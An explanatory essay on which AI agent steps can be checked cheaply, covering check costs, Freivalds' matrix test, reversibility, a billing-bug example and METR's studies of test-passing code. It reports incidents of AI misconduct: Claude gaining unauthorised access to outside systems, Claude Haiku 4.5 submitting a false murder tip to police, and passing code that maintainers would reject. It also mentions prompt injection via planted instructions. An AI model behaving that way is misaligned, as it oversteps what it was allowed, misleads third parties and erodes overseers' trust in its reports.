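# Which AI agent steps can be verified cheaply, and where human oversight must remain

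## What does it mean to verify an agent's step, and what makes a check cheap?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, which read or change something outside the model, such as a search engine, a file system, a mailbox or a bank's payment service. A step is one decision or action by the agent, such as a tool call, an edit, a message or a choice of plan. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's steps and what its tools returned. Verifying a step means getting a verdict on it from a checker, which can be a program, a proof tool, another model or a person. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes the usual agent as a language model in a loop that runs until the model signals that it has finished, so no component outside the loop can reject the result. Two of the paper's conditions for verification fix this. The verdict must come from a component other than the one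 that produced the work, and the software running the agent must enforce the verdict.

Verifying an agent's step can mean checking whether the agent had permission to take it, whether it carried the step out correctly, or whether the step was the right thing to do. Suppose a company's agent receives an invoice for €4,800 by email, looks up the purchase order, sends the money and files the email. If the agent may pay listed suppliers up to €5,000, a few lines of code can check permission from the payment request alone. Checking that it paid correctly requires comparing the amount and account number with the invoice and the order. Whether it should have paid may depend on facts missing from the agent's trace, such as a buyer's agreement by telephone to hold the money back because the goods arrived broken. A step can pass one of these checks and fail another. An agent can send the right sum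 to the right account without permission, or follow every rule while paying a bill that the company should have disputed. Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the need.

A specification states what counts as correct, precisely enough to check against. It can call for an outcome check, which tests whether the agent reached the goal, a process check, which tests whether its steps were sound, or both. For the invoice, a receipt from the bank satisfies an outcome check even if the agent never opened the purchase order. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which AI models write checkers for agent tasks, includes an instruction that the checker must confirm that the key actions and messages really happened and the preconditions were met, even if the final result looks reasonable.

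### What a check costs

Somebody has to write the specification, and then the check has to run. The evidence may take time to arrive, while work or money stands idle. The checker will also make mistakes. A false accept passes something wrong, a false reject blocks something right, and somebody bears the loss in either case. For a single step the expected cost is roughly

S/N + R + W + e·a·L + (1 − e)·b·M

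Here S is the cost of the specification, N is the number of steps that use it, R is the cost of running the check, and W is the cost of waiting. A fraction e of the steps are wrong. The checker passes a fraction a of the wrong steps, at a loss of L each, and blocks a fraction b of the correct steps, each of which costs M to sort out.

In an invented example, the rules for checking invoices cost €3,200 to write and are used for 10,000 payments, and running the check and waiting for it cost nothing. One payment in a hundred is wrong. The checker passes a tenth of the wrong payments, at a loss of €2,000 each, and blocks 2% of the right ones, at €15 each for a clerk's time. The specification then costs 32 cents per payment, false rejects cost 30 cents and false accepts cost €2.00, so the check costs €2.62 per payment even though it is free to run.

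In Afoud and Wu's pilot study, checks written as fixed program logic made eight of the nine corrections observed, at no marginal cost, though in only 47 runs on five questions with one small model. But Afoud and Wu write that such a check provides "repeatability, not correctness". It passes any error that its rule does not express.

A checker can easily avoid passing wrong steps by blocking everything, or avoid blocking right ones by passing everything. *Veritas* rules out both strategies by requiring, at minimum, that a checker pass correct candidates and fail wrong ones.

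### Why checking can be cheaper than doing

Solving a Sudoku involves trying digits against constraints that interact, and backing out of dead ends. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Computer scientists place such problems in the class NP, roughly those whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly, however long they took to find.

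Many answers are no easier to check than to produce. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes as much work as adding, and with essays whose claims take longer to check than to write. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured the difference for agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that may require browsing hundreds of websites. The model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by language models brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than on tasks such as factual recall, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

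*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems correctly more often than they produced correct steps. But a model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so only accuracy above that rate is evidence that a model can check its steps.

A test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 makes it possible to count both sides exactly. Someone supplies three n × n tables of numbers, the matrices A, B and C, and claims that C is the product AB. The schoolbook method of computing AB takes n³ multiplications, a billion for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. Freivalds' test never computes the product. It works as follows:

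1. Draw a random vector r, a column of n numbers, each 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr, and reject C if the two results differ.

One trial requires three matrix-vector products (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). Each takes about n² multiplications, for a total of about 3 million. If C is correct, the two results agree for every r, so the test never falsely rejects.

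If C is wrong, the test catches the error only for some choices of r. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a small example. A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so AB is the identity too, and both rows of C are (0, 1). AB − C therefore has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). With r = (1, 1), the 1 and the −1 cancel, and the test misses the error. With r = (1, 0), they don't cancel, and the test catches it. Of the four possible vectors, two expose the error and two miss it.

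No error has a higher chance than that of passing. If the product is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. When every coin toss is fixed except the one that multiplies this entry, the two outcomes of the remaining toss give results for that row that differ by the entry itself, so at most one of them can be zero. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the billion needed to recompute the product.

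Freivalds' test saves operations by using randomness. Chen proved that a checker which uses no randomness and must be right on every input needs, as matrices grow, essentially as many operations as multiplication itself. A preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026 claims that the number of operations needed to multiply n by n matrices grows as n^(9/4). This surprised Aaronson (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*), whose colleagues had often been confident that the exponent was 2. If the preprint is right, the operation count of Freivalds' test, which grows as n², will always grow more slowly than that of multiplication. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the exponent matters little. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the preprint's lower limit for a fixed size as n^(9/4)/2. That comes to about 2.8 million multiplications,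 close to the number needed for a single trial of Freivalds' test. At that size, the test takes few operations compared with the methods people use, but nobody has shown that it takes fewer than every possible method.

Small changes to a task can remove the shortcut for checking it. *Maverick* (2026), which applies Freivalds' test to AI computations that a user runs on someone else's machine, notes that checking a single matrix-vector product takes as much computation as doing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* lists matrix products among the tasks without a shortcut, but that is true only if the checker cannot use randomness.

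People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests. With an answer key, checking a competition math problem is trivial, and with good test cases, a program can check code that would be tedious to read. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without the key, checking the bare answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. It helps if the solver also provides the derivation, because a checker with limited computing power can follow a derivation it could not have found. An answer key or a set of tests shifts work from running the check to writing the specification, which is worthwhile when the same specification serves many steps.

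### The verifier's law and the objection to it

Wei concluded from such cases that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, which he calls the verifier's law. Verifiability in this sense has five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality, not just passed or failed. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

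The law is about training, and Wei's evidence for it is limited. AI has solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to verify, but Wei also observes that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, so the sample contains few cases that could have counted against the law. If the law holds even approximately, agents will tend to be less competent at steps that are harder to check, which is awkward for oversight. Easy verification also requires people to agree on what is good, and engineering cannot create that agreement. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree about the right answer, no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate.

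The essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people who find checking easier than doing are thinking of problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. Its counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, although the newsletter Computer Things notes that checkers can still work on restricted kinds of program.

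The example depends on who picks the program. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) studies the case in which the program is given. In that case, as people usually expect, finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone proposes.

Several replies to the essay rely on the customer's freedom to refuse work that is hard to check. A customer who asks for a program that halts can send back an obscure one or demand a proof that it halts. A checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls runs instantly and never passes a program that fails to halt, but it also rejects most useful software, including programs that do halt. Similarly, a large number that is the product of exactly two primes is easy to make but very hard to recognise unless the maker supplies the two factors.

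One reply attributes the difficulty instead to the possibility that someone is choosing the object to fool the checker. Trivial halting programs are easy to recognise, but checking becomes hard when the checker must be right about whatever an opponent might submit. The participants disagree about how much this matters for delegating work to AI. One side stresses that a security hole is easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation useful. The other answers that confirming one hole does not show that there are no others, and that reviewers of papers find their job easy only because nobody requires them to catch every error. Much of the dispute is about how many false accepts are acceptable.

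In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), Freivalds' test uses random vectors with entries from a very large range, and three trials push the chance of passing a wrong product below 1 in 2^182. This guarantee holds only if the untrusted machine commits to its answer before it learns the vectors, because otherwise it could construct a wrong product that passes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calculates how the guarantee weakens when the dialogue with the model, instead of fresh randomness, sometimes determines the test vector. If that happens half the time, the bound on the chance of passing a wrong product rises from 1/2 to 3/4 for one trial, and from less than one in a million to about 1 in 300 for 20 trials.

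With agents, the opponent may be an outsider who plants instructions in an email that the agent reads. Even without an opponent, training an agent on a checker's verdicts reinforces whatever passes, including the errors that the checker misses.

### When the evidence arrives

However good a checker is, it can't check a step until the evidence exists. For the €4,800 payment, the evidence about permission is in the request and the list of approved suppliers. Both exist before the agent pays, so a check can still prevent the payment. Evidence that the money reached the right account comes just after the payment, with the bank's receipt. A check that finds a mistake at that point can only lead to a repair, and its usefulness depends on whether the bank can return the money.

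Other evidence comes much later. A fault in a delivered machine may appear after a year of use. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes affordable checking one of its two conditions for automating a task safely. It cites chemists who synthesised thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term effects, and financiers who sold complex debt securities before the crash of 2008. An agent can repeat the same mistake until such evidence arrives. If it pays 10,000 invoices a year, it will have made thousands of further payments by the time the first machine fails.

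Some questions are never settled by evidence. A company usually can't learn whether a different supplier would have served it better, because it doesn't buy the same machine from both. Nor can anyone confirm that a program runs forever only by watching it, because it might still stop later.

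## Which agent steps are cheap to check, and which are not?

The effort needed to check a step depends mostly on seven properties: how soon the evidence arrives, whether a specification exists before the agent acts, whether anyone can observe the result, whether anyone can undo the step, how much background knowledge the checker needs to judge it, how far success is a matter of preference, and whether a hostile party could have shaped what the agent read.

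Most of these appear in some form in research on delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, describes a task by eleven characteristics. Seven are complexity, criticality (how much harm a failure would do), uncertainty of circumstances, duration, cost, resource requirements, and legal, ethical or operational constraints. The other four bear most directly on checking: verifiability (how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome), reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects), contextuality (how much outside information the task needs and how sensitive that information is), and subjectivity (how far success depends on preference rather than fact).

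How easily a checker can verify a step depends mostly on the step's other properties. One is whether a specification already exists. A contract's price formula exists before any agent computes a refund, and the work of writing it is spread across all the refunds. Another is whether a program can observe the outcome. A program can read a bank balance, but it can't tell whether a letter reassured a customer, and the company hears only from the customers who write back.

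Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks needing a lot of context expose more private data, and the same is true of checking them. Someone judging whether a letter suits a particular customer needs to read that customer's correspondence, so one more party sees it. When success is a matter of preference, as in their example of designing a compelling logo, a person usually has to say what they want over several rounds. People also disagree about which actions are risky enough to need a check.

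The eleven characteristics omit two things that a checker needs to know. The first is how long the evidence takes to appear, since duration covers only the time the task takes. An agent can change a price formula in a minute, but the first invoices that use it may not go out until the end of the month. The second is whether an opponent influenced the inputs, since uncertainty covers only ambiguous inputs. This matters because an opponent can deliberately exploit a checker's weaknesses. A checker that passes one wrong payment in ten lets through a tenth of the accidental errors, but somebody who works out which wrong payments it passes can make every fraudulent payment that way. Researchers have built tests for this danger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions AgentDojo, which tests how untrusted content can redirect an agent, and InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions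 planted in material that an agent's tools return.

### Why checking and undoing are separate questions

Tomašev and colleagues give three examples of irreversible tasks: executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to someone outside the organisation. A program can confirm within a second that the trade had the ordered price and quantity, that the database is gone, or that the mail server accepted the message, but confirming an action doesn't reverse it. By contrast, a wrong theory about why a machine failed may take an expert a day to refute, but dropping it does no harm if nobody has acted on it.

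Verifiability and reversibility also affect different parts of a check's cost. Verifiability determines what the specification, the run and the wait cost, and how often the checker errs, while reversibility determines the loss when a wrong step gets through. In the earlier invoice example, false accepts cost an average of €2.00 per payment because each one lost the company €2,000. If the bank returned any wrong payment for a €20 fee, the same mistakes would cost an average of €0.02 per payment.

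That figure assumes the company notices every mistake. Suppose the bank returns money only within ten days, and the company notices nine in ten of its wrong payments by then. The average loss per wrong payment is then 0.9 × €20 + 0.1 × €2,000, or €218, of which €200 comes from the payments not noticed in time. A reversible step therefore needs a later check, because without one it does as much damage as an irreversible step.

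An irreversible step also has to be checked before the agent takes it. In a paper on who answers for agents that work unsupervised, Shi and DiFranzo argue that people should concentrate their attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. Asking for consent after the payment or message has been sent is too late. They point out that one run of an agent can include both reversible and irreversible steps. For example, the company can restore its code to yesterday's version, but a message sent in the same run stays public.

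### A billing bug from complaint to report

An invented example shows how these properties vary across the steps of one task. A software company bills its customers monthly. Several complain that they paid too much after changing plan, and a manager tells an agent to fix the bug and put things right. The agent finds that since March the billing program has charged customers who change plan for a full month of both plans, instead of for the days they were on each. A customer who moved from a €30 plan to a €50 plan after ten days of a 30-day month owed €10.00 plus €33.33 but paid €80.00, and is due a refund of €36.67. The agent lists 412 affected customers, corrects the code, refunds the customers and writes to them. The times and costs below are rough estimates.

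| Step | What would settle whether it is right | When | Cost of checking | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The manager's answer to a question about what "put things right" covers | At once if the agent asks, otherwise when someone objects | Minutes of the manager's time | Yes, until later steps rely on it |
| Find the cause | Reproducing the overcharge, then ruling out other causes | Minutes for the first part, up to a month for the second | Seconds of computing, then hours of an engineer's time | Yes, nothing has changed yet |
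| Edit the code | Tests, and an engineer's reading of the change | Within the hour | Seconds of computing, half an hour of reading | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Run the tests | The test program's own record | At once | Almost nothing | Nothing to undo on a separate copy |
| Query affected customers | A complete list from an independent source, which rarely exists | Partly at once, partly when a missed customer complains | From minutes to days | The list, yes; the agent's access to the data, no |
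| Compute refunds | Recomputing them from the contract's formula | At once | Almost nothing | Yes, until payment |
| Deploy the new code | Correct invoices from the live system | Minutes for a sample, up to a month for all | Low for a sample | The code, yes; invoices already sent, no |
| Pay the refunds | Amounts and accounts that match the refund list, then the bank's receipts | Mostly before payment | Almost nothing | Only if the bank or the customer cooperates |
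| Write the emails | Names and amounts from the list; a person's judgement of the wording | Before sending | Seconds for the figures, minutes per text for the wording | Yes |
| Send the emails | Addresses that match the list, and receipts for the refunds they mention | Before sending | Almost nothing | No |
| Report to the manager | Comparison with the trace, including what the report leaves out | At once | From minutes to hours | The text, yes; decisions based on it, perhaps not |

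The easiest checks are easy partly because they rely on earlier answers without testing them. Suppose that 40 of the 412 customers had negotiated a flat fee and were never overcharged. The refund program applies the formula correctly to them, the payments match the list, the bank confirms the payments, and the emails state the right sums. All four checks pass, but 40 customers receive money they aren't owed, because each check established only that a step was right given the list.

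Errors in the top rows are easiest to correct before the agent deploys the code, but they are also hardest to see then. Until deployment, almost everything the agent has done sits on the company's own machines, and an engineer can throw it away. Most of the evidence that would expose a wrong diagnosis or an incomplete list arrives afterwards, as invoices and complaints.

Several steps have a part that a program can check and a part that it can't. Splitting a task into smaller parts lets a program check more of it, but some of it usually still needs judgement. For example, a program can compare the figures in the final report with the trace, but a reader who understands the business has to judge whether the report leaves out something the manager needed to know. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a concise summary can hide the point at which the agent took the decisive action, and that the system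 that acted may also have written the explanation and validation that justify the action.

### The request and the cause

An agent's interpretation of a request can't be checked against a specification, because the specification comes from that interpretation. "Put things right" might mean money or a credit against the next bill. It might include customers who have since left, or those whom the support desk has already compensated. The agent will write tests that match whichever reading it chooses, so an agent that refunds only current customers can pass all its own tests even if the user meant to include former ones.

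The manager could settle the question in two minutes, but only if the agent recognises that there is something to ask. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. In current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions set the boundary of this zone, and the model complies with any request that does not trigger a violation. Their design goal is for agents to notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person. However, an agent that asked about every ambiguity would take up the time that delegation was meant to save.

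It is easier to check that a diagnosed cause is real than to check that it is the only one. An engineer can show that one line of code produces an overcharge by changing that line, rerunning the billing program and seeing the error disappear. But to show that nothing else produces it, she has to rule out causes she may not have thought of, such as a second fault that affects only customers who pay annually.

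A fix can also remove the symptom and leave the cause. If the agent caps each bill at the price of the more expensive plan, the customer from the example pays €50.00 instead of €80.00, and a test that no one pays more than that price will pass. The correct bill is €43.33. A test against the contract's formula would catch the remaining €6.67 error, but only if whoever wrote the test understood that the bug was in how days were counted, not in the size of the total.

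### Claims that nothing was missed

The agent's statement that the bug affected 412 customers means that the company overcharged these 412 and nobody else. A program can confirm the first claim from their records, but the second is about everyone who isn't on the list.

The work needed to check the second claim depends on the data. If the company has 40,000 other customers and its database holds every change of plan, a program can recompute all their bills in minutes. If staff agreed some changes by telephone and noted them only in free-form correspondence, a clerk could instead read the files of 300 customers drawn at random. A single affected customer among them would refute the claim. If 1% of the 40,000 were affected, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore make a rate above 1% unlikely, but 1% is 400 customers, nearly as many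 as the agent found. Lowering that limit to 40 customers would require reading about 3,000 files.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem when it searched for misconduct by its own models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of its hacking ability, which a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of individual runs, and in July 2026 reported three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent's search to decide which transcripts to examine, and that search missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missed set in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found in it a fourth incident, dating from January.

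Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases again is useful, but four cases make it a weak test. A search with an 80% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four 41% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner company, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an unknown fifth case. The huge number of transcripts does not remove this uncertainty, because an incident with none of the signs the first pass looked for would be missing from the 9.2 million, however carefully Claude read them.

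### Text sent to other people

A program can check the names, amounts and addresses in the 412 emails against the refund list, but it has much less to check the rest of the text against. A sentence like "we accept full responsibility for any costs this caused you" might commit the company to paying customers' overdraft charges, and no list of forbidden phrases covers every way of saying that. A person can judge one standard text in a few minutes, but if the agent writes each email individually, reading them all at two minutes each takes almost 14 hours.

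Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent such a text to the police on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved killings. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote in the form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, adds that the model also wrote that it recalled a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the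 form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and reports minimal real-world impact from the cases found so far. The tip did little harm. The police department found that it was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. But Anthropic discovered the submission only on 28 September, 72 days after the model made it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The department called the delay unacceptable.

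In the billing example, checks come late because the evidence arrives late. Here the evidence was complete before the model submitted anything. A language model had not been standing on a street in Philadelphia, so anyone who read that step in the trace could have rejected it within seconds. The hard part was knowing which step to read. Checking the tip would have been harder for the police. If the site had passed it on, they would have had an anonymous message with no trace and nobody to call back, and an investigator would have had to spend time testing it.

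The rules given to the model did not help either. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening an account, giving personal data, buying anything and making a destructive submission, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A program that enforced the first four prohibitions would have let the tip through. Recognizing the tip as a destructive submission requires knowing what a false statement can do to a murder inquiry, and a simple rule lacks that background. A ban on all form submissions would have blocked the tip, but also harmless site searches and many of the example tasks the model was there to perform.

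Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view. If that is right, the mistake began when the model misread the task and treated a working police form as an exercise. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. Because the builders already knew about those cases, the tests give only limited evidence that the tools would block new ones.

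### People who never asked for the work

The police had not asked Claude for anything. Agents also affect bystanders in ordinary work. Shi and DiFranzo give the examples of a change to shared code that alters a colleague's work, a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip, and an office agent that sends a message in an employee's name. In the billing task, a reseller may have bought subscriptions for its own clients and passed on the overcharge. The refund would then go to the reseller's card, as the list requires, and the clients who paid the overcharge would get nothing.

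Such effects are hard to check because the people who have the evidence don't know that an agent acted. The reseller's clients, for example, can't complain about a refund they have never heard of. Even someone who notices a problem may be unable to identify the action that caused it or find out who can correct it.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see which controls were clearly visible. Forty documents clearly showed control over the agent's access to tools, and 37 clearly showed monitoring records. Only 6 made clear where someone could stop the agent, 4 made clear whether the checker was independent, 2 made clear how to recover from a mistake, and 1 made clear how to contest an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the low counts don't come from selecting vague ones. But a research paper on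 tool use wouldn't normally describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. The counts measure what outsiders can learn about these systems, and the lack of public information is a large part of the problem for bystanders affected by them.

### Harmless steps that do harm together

The billing agent needs to read customers' bank details to pay them and send emails to inform them. Each step passes a permission check, but if the agent attaches the file of bank details to one of the emails, the two steps together cause a data breach. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a step which only reads may need no interruption. That is sensible for most reading, but an agent can disclose what it has read in its next message.

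Amounts can add up in the same way. A limit of €5,000 per payment allows three payments of €4,000 to one account. The order of steps matters too. If the agent pays the refunds before it deploys the corrected code, a billing run in between will overcharge anyone who has just changed plan, making the list of 412 out of date before the emails go out. An email that says "we have refunded you" is true only if the payment has already gone through.

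Checking combinations of steps is hard because somebody first has to say which ones are harmful. A program can quickly run through the 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three in a 200-step trace, but nobody has ever considered most of those groups. Once a person has thought of a rule, such as a daily limit per account, a runtime monitor that reads the trace as it grows can easily enforce it.

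The problem gets worse when the sequence runs through several agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe chains of delegation in which each agent carries out any request that looks acceptable in isolation, so a small misunderstanding of the original purpose spreads down the chain. For example, one agent asks for a list of affected customers, another adds their bank details because the payment step needs them, and a third sends "the customer file" to an outside mailing service. If each agent keeps only its own trace, no single record contains all three steps.

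## What do tests establish about an agent's work, and what do they miss?

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A test suite is a collection of tests. If the whole suite passes, the program gave the expected output on those inputs in that run, but we can only infer that it is also right on other inputs.

Each test needs a source for the expected output. Software researchers call this source an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. In the billing example, the contract's formula gives €43.33 for a customer who moves from the €30 plan to the €50 plan after ten days of a 30-day month, and a clerk can work out a few such cases by hand. For thousands of customers she would need a program, and the company's only one has the bug. It can still serve as an oracle for customers who never changed plan, because it billed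 them correctly. For the others, somebody has to write a second program from the contract. If the agent writes that one too, both programs may misread the contract in the same way.

### How wrong code passes

Suppose the agent corrects the bug with this function, which takes the two monthly prices, the number of days on the old plan and the length of the month:

```
def bill(old, new, day, month):
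    return round(old * day / 30 + new * (30 - day) / 30, 2)
```

The agent tests the function on a 30-day month with changes after 10, 0 and 30 days. It returns €43.33, €50.00 and €30.00, all correct. But the function never uses the length of the month. In July, a customer who changes after 10 days owes €43.55 and gets a bill for €43.33. A thousand more tests with other prices and dates would also pass if they all used 30-day months.

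Some tests check a rule that every correct answer must follow, so they don't need an expected figure. For example, a customer who "changes" from a €30 plan to another €30 plan should pay €30. The faulty function passes this test in every month because its two fractions always add up to one. Another rule is that a customer who changes on the last day should pay the old price. This test exposes the bug in a 31-day month, when the function returns €29.33 instead of €30.00. Both rules are correct and equally easy to check, and it isn't possible to tell from the rules alone which one will catch the bug.

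Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a bug affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 tests. Good testers deliberately choose inputs such as empty lists and the last day of the month, which helps with the kinds of bug they have in mind. But an error remained in a standard Java search routine for nearly a decade because it appeared only when two positions in a list added up to more than the computer's whole-number format could hold, and nobody had tested the routine on a list that long.

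The same paper describes six bugs in widely used Python libraries that the libraries' own tests missed and a formal specification catches. One was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in a function that lists derangements, the rearrangements of a list in which no item keeps its place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. This makes no difference for a list that is already sorted, such as (0, 1), but for (1, 0) the function accepted (1, 0) itself, because it differs from (0, 1) in both places. The specification requires that, for every list, any candidate the function accepts must differ from that list in every position, so it covers unsorted lists even if the person writing it never thought of them.

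The symbolic mathematics library SymPy misidentified x⁴ + y² = c as a sum of fourth powers. The machine-learning library scikit-learn returned a bare number instead of a one-item list when a model had a single input, and the astronomy library Astropy could treat a file with the wrong extension as an astronomical image.

Amrollahi and colleagues wrote these specifications from the bug reports and chose the six from about twenty attempts. Someone who already knows about a bug can also write a test for it, and for the derangements bug one unsorted list would be enough. The cases therefore show that a general specification covers inputs nobody listed, but not that the developers would have written it before the bug appeared. Amrollahi and colleagues also deliberately left a gap in the derangement specification, which a function can satisfy by rejecting every candidate.

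### Passing the tests and being accepted

In March 2026 the evaluator METR compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, and a program runs tests on the result. METR paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes addressed 95 of the problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

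The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

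Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Together the two gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, and METR's margins of error don't include it.

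The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two count as test errors, because the tests were not designed to judge style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes from it that passed the tests and still had faults in their core function. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

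Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do, and expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes, but METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of an agent's work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent changes reflected clear failures by the agent. This matters less in METR's study, where the reviewers had to look at the code and give a reason.

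METR's *Research Update* had found the same pattern on a smaller scale in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes in full and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one got the core function wrong. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original author had needed for the whole task. On this evidence, changes that passed the tests saved work, but a person still had to read and complete them.

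### Measurements on newer models

All the models in METR's studies are now old. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 against standards written by more than 20 maintainers. A solution that breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential scores zero, and the others are scored for quality. On the 100 hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 on version 1.1 of the same set, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, though changes to the benchmark may explain some of the rise. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent. The benchmark doesn't report how many of the rejected solutions passed ordinary tests, so we can't tell from it whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

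In one of its tasks, the code had a fault that a reviewer could find but no test of its output could detect. The maintainer of a C++ project asked for a single function through which the program would print every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but its code sent only the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. If somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

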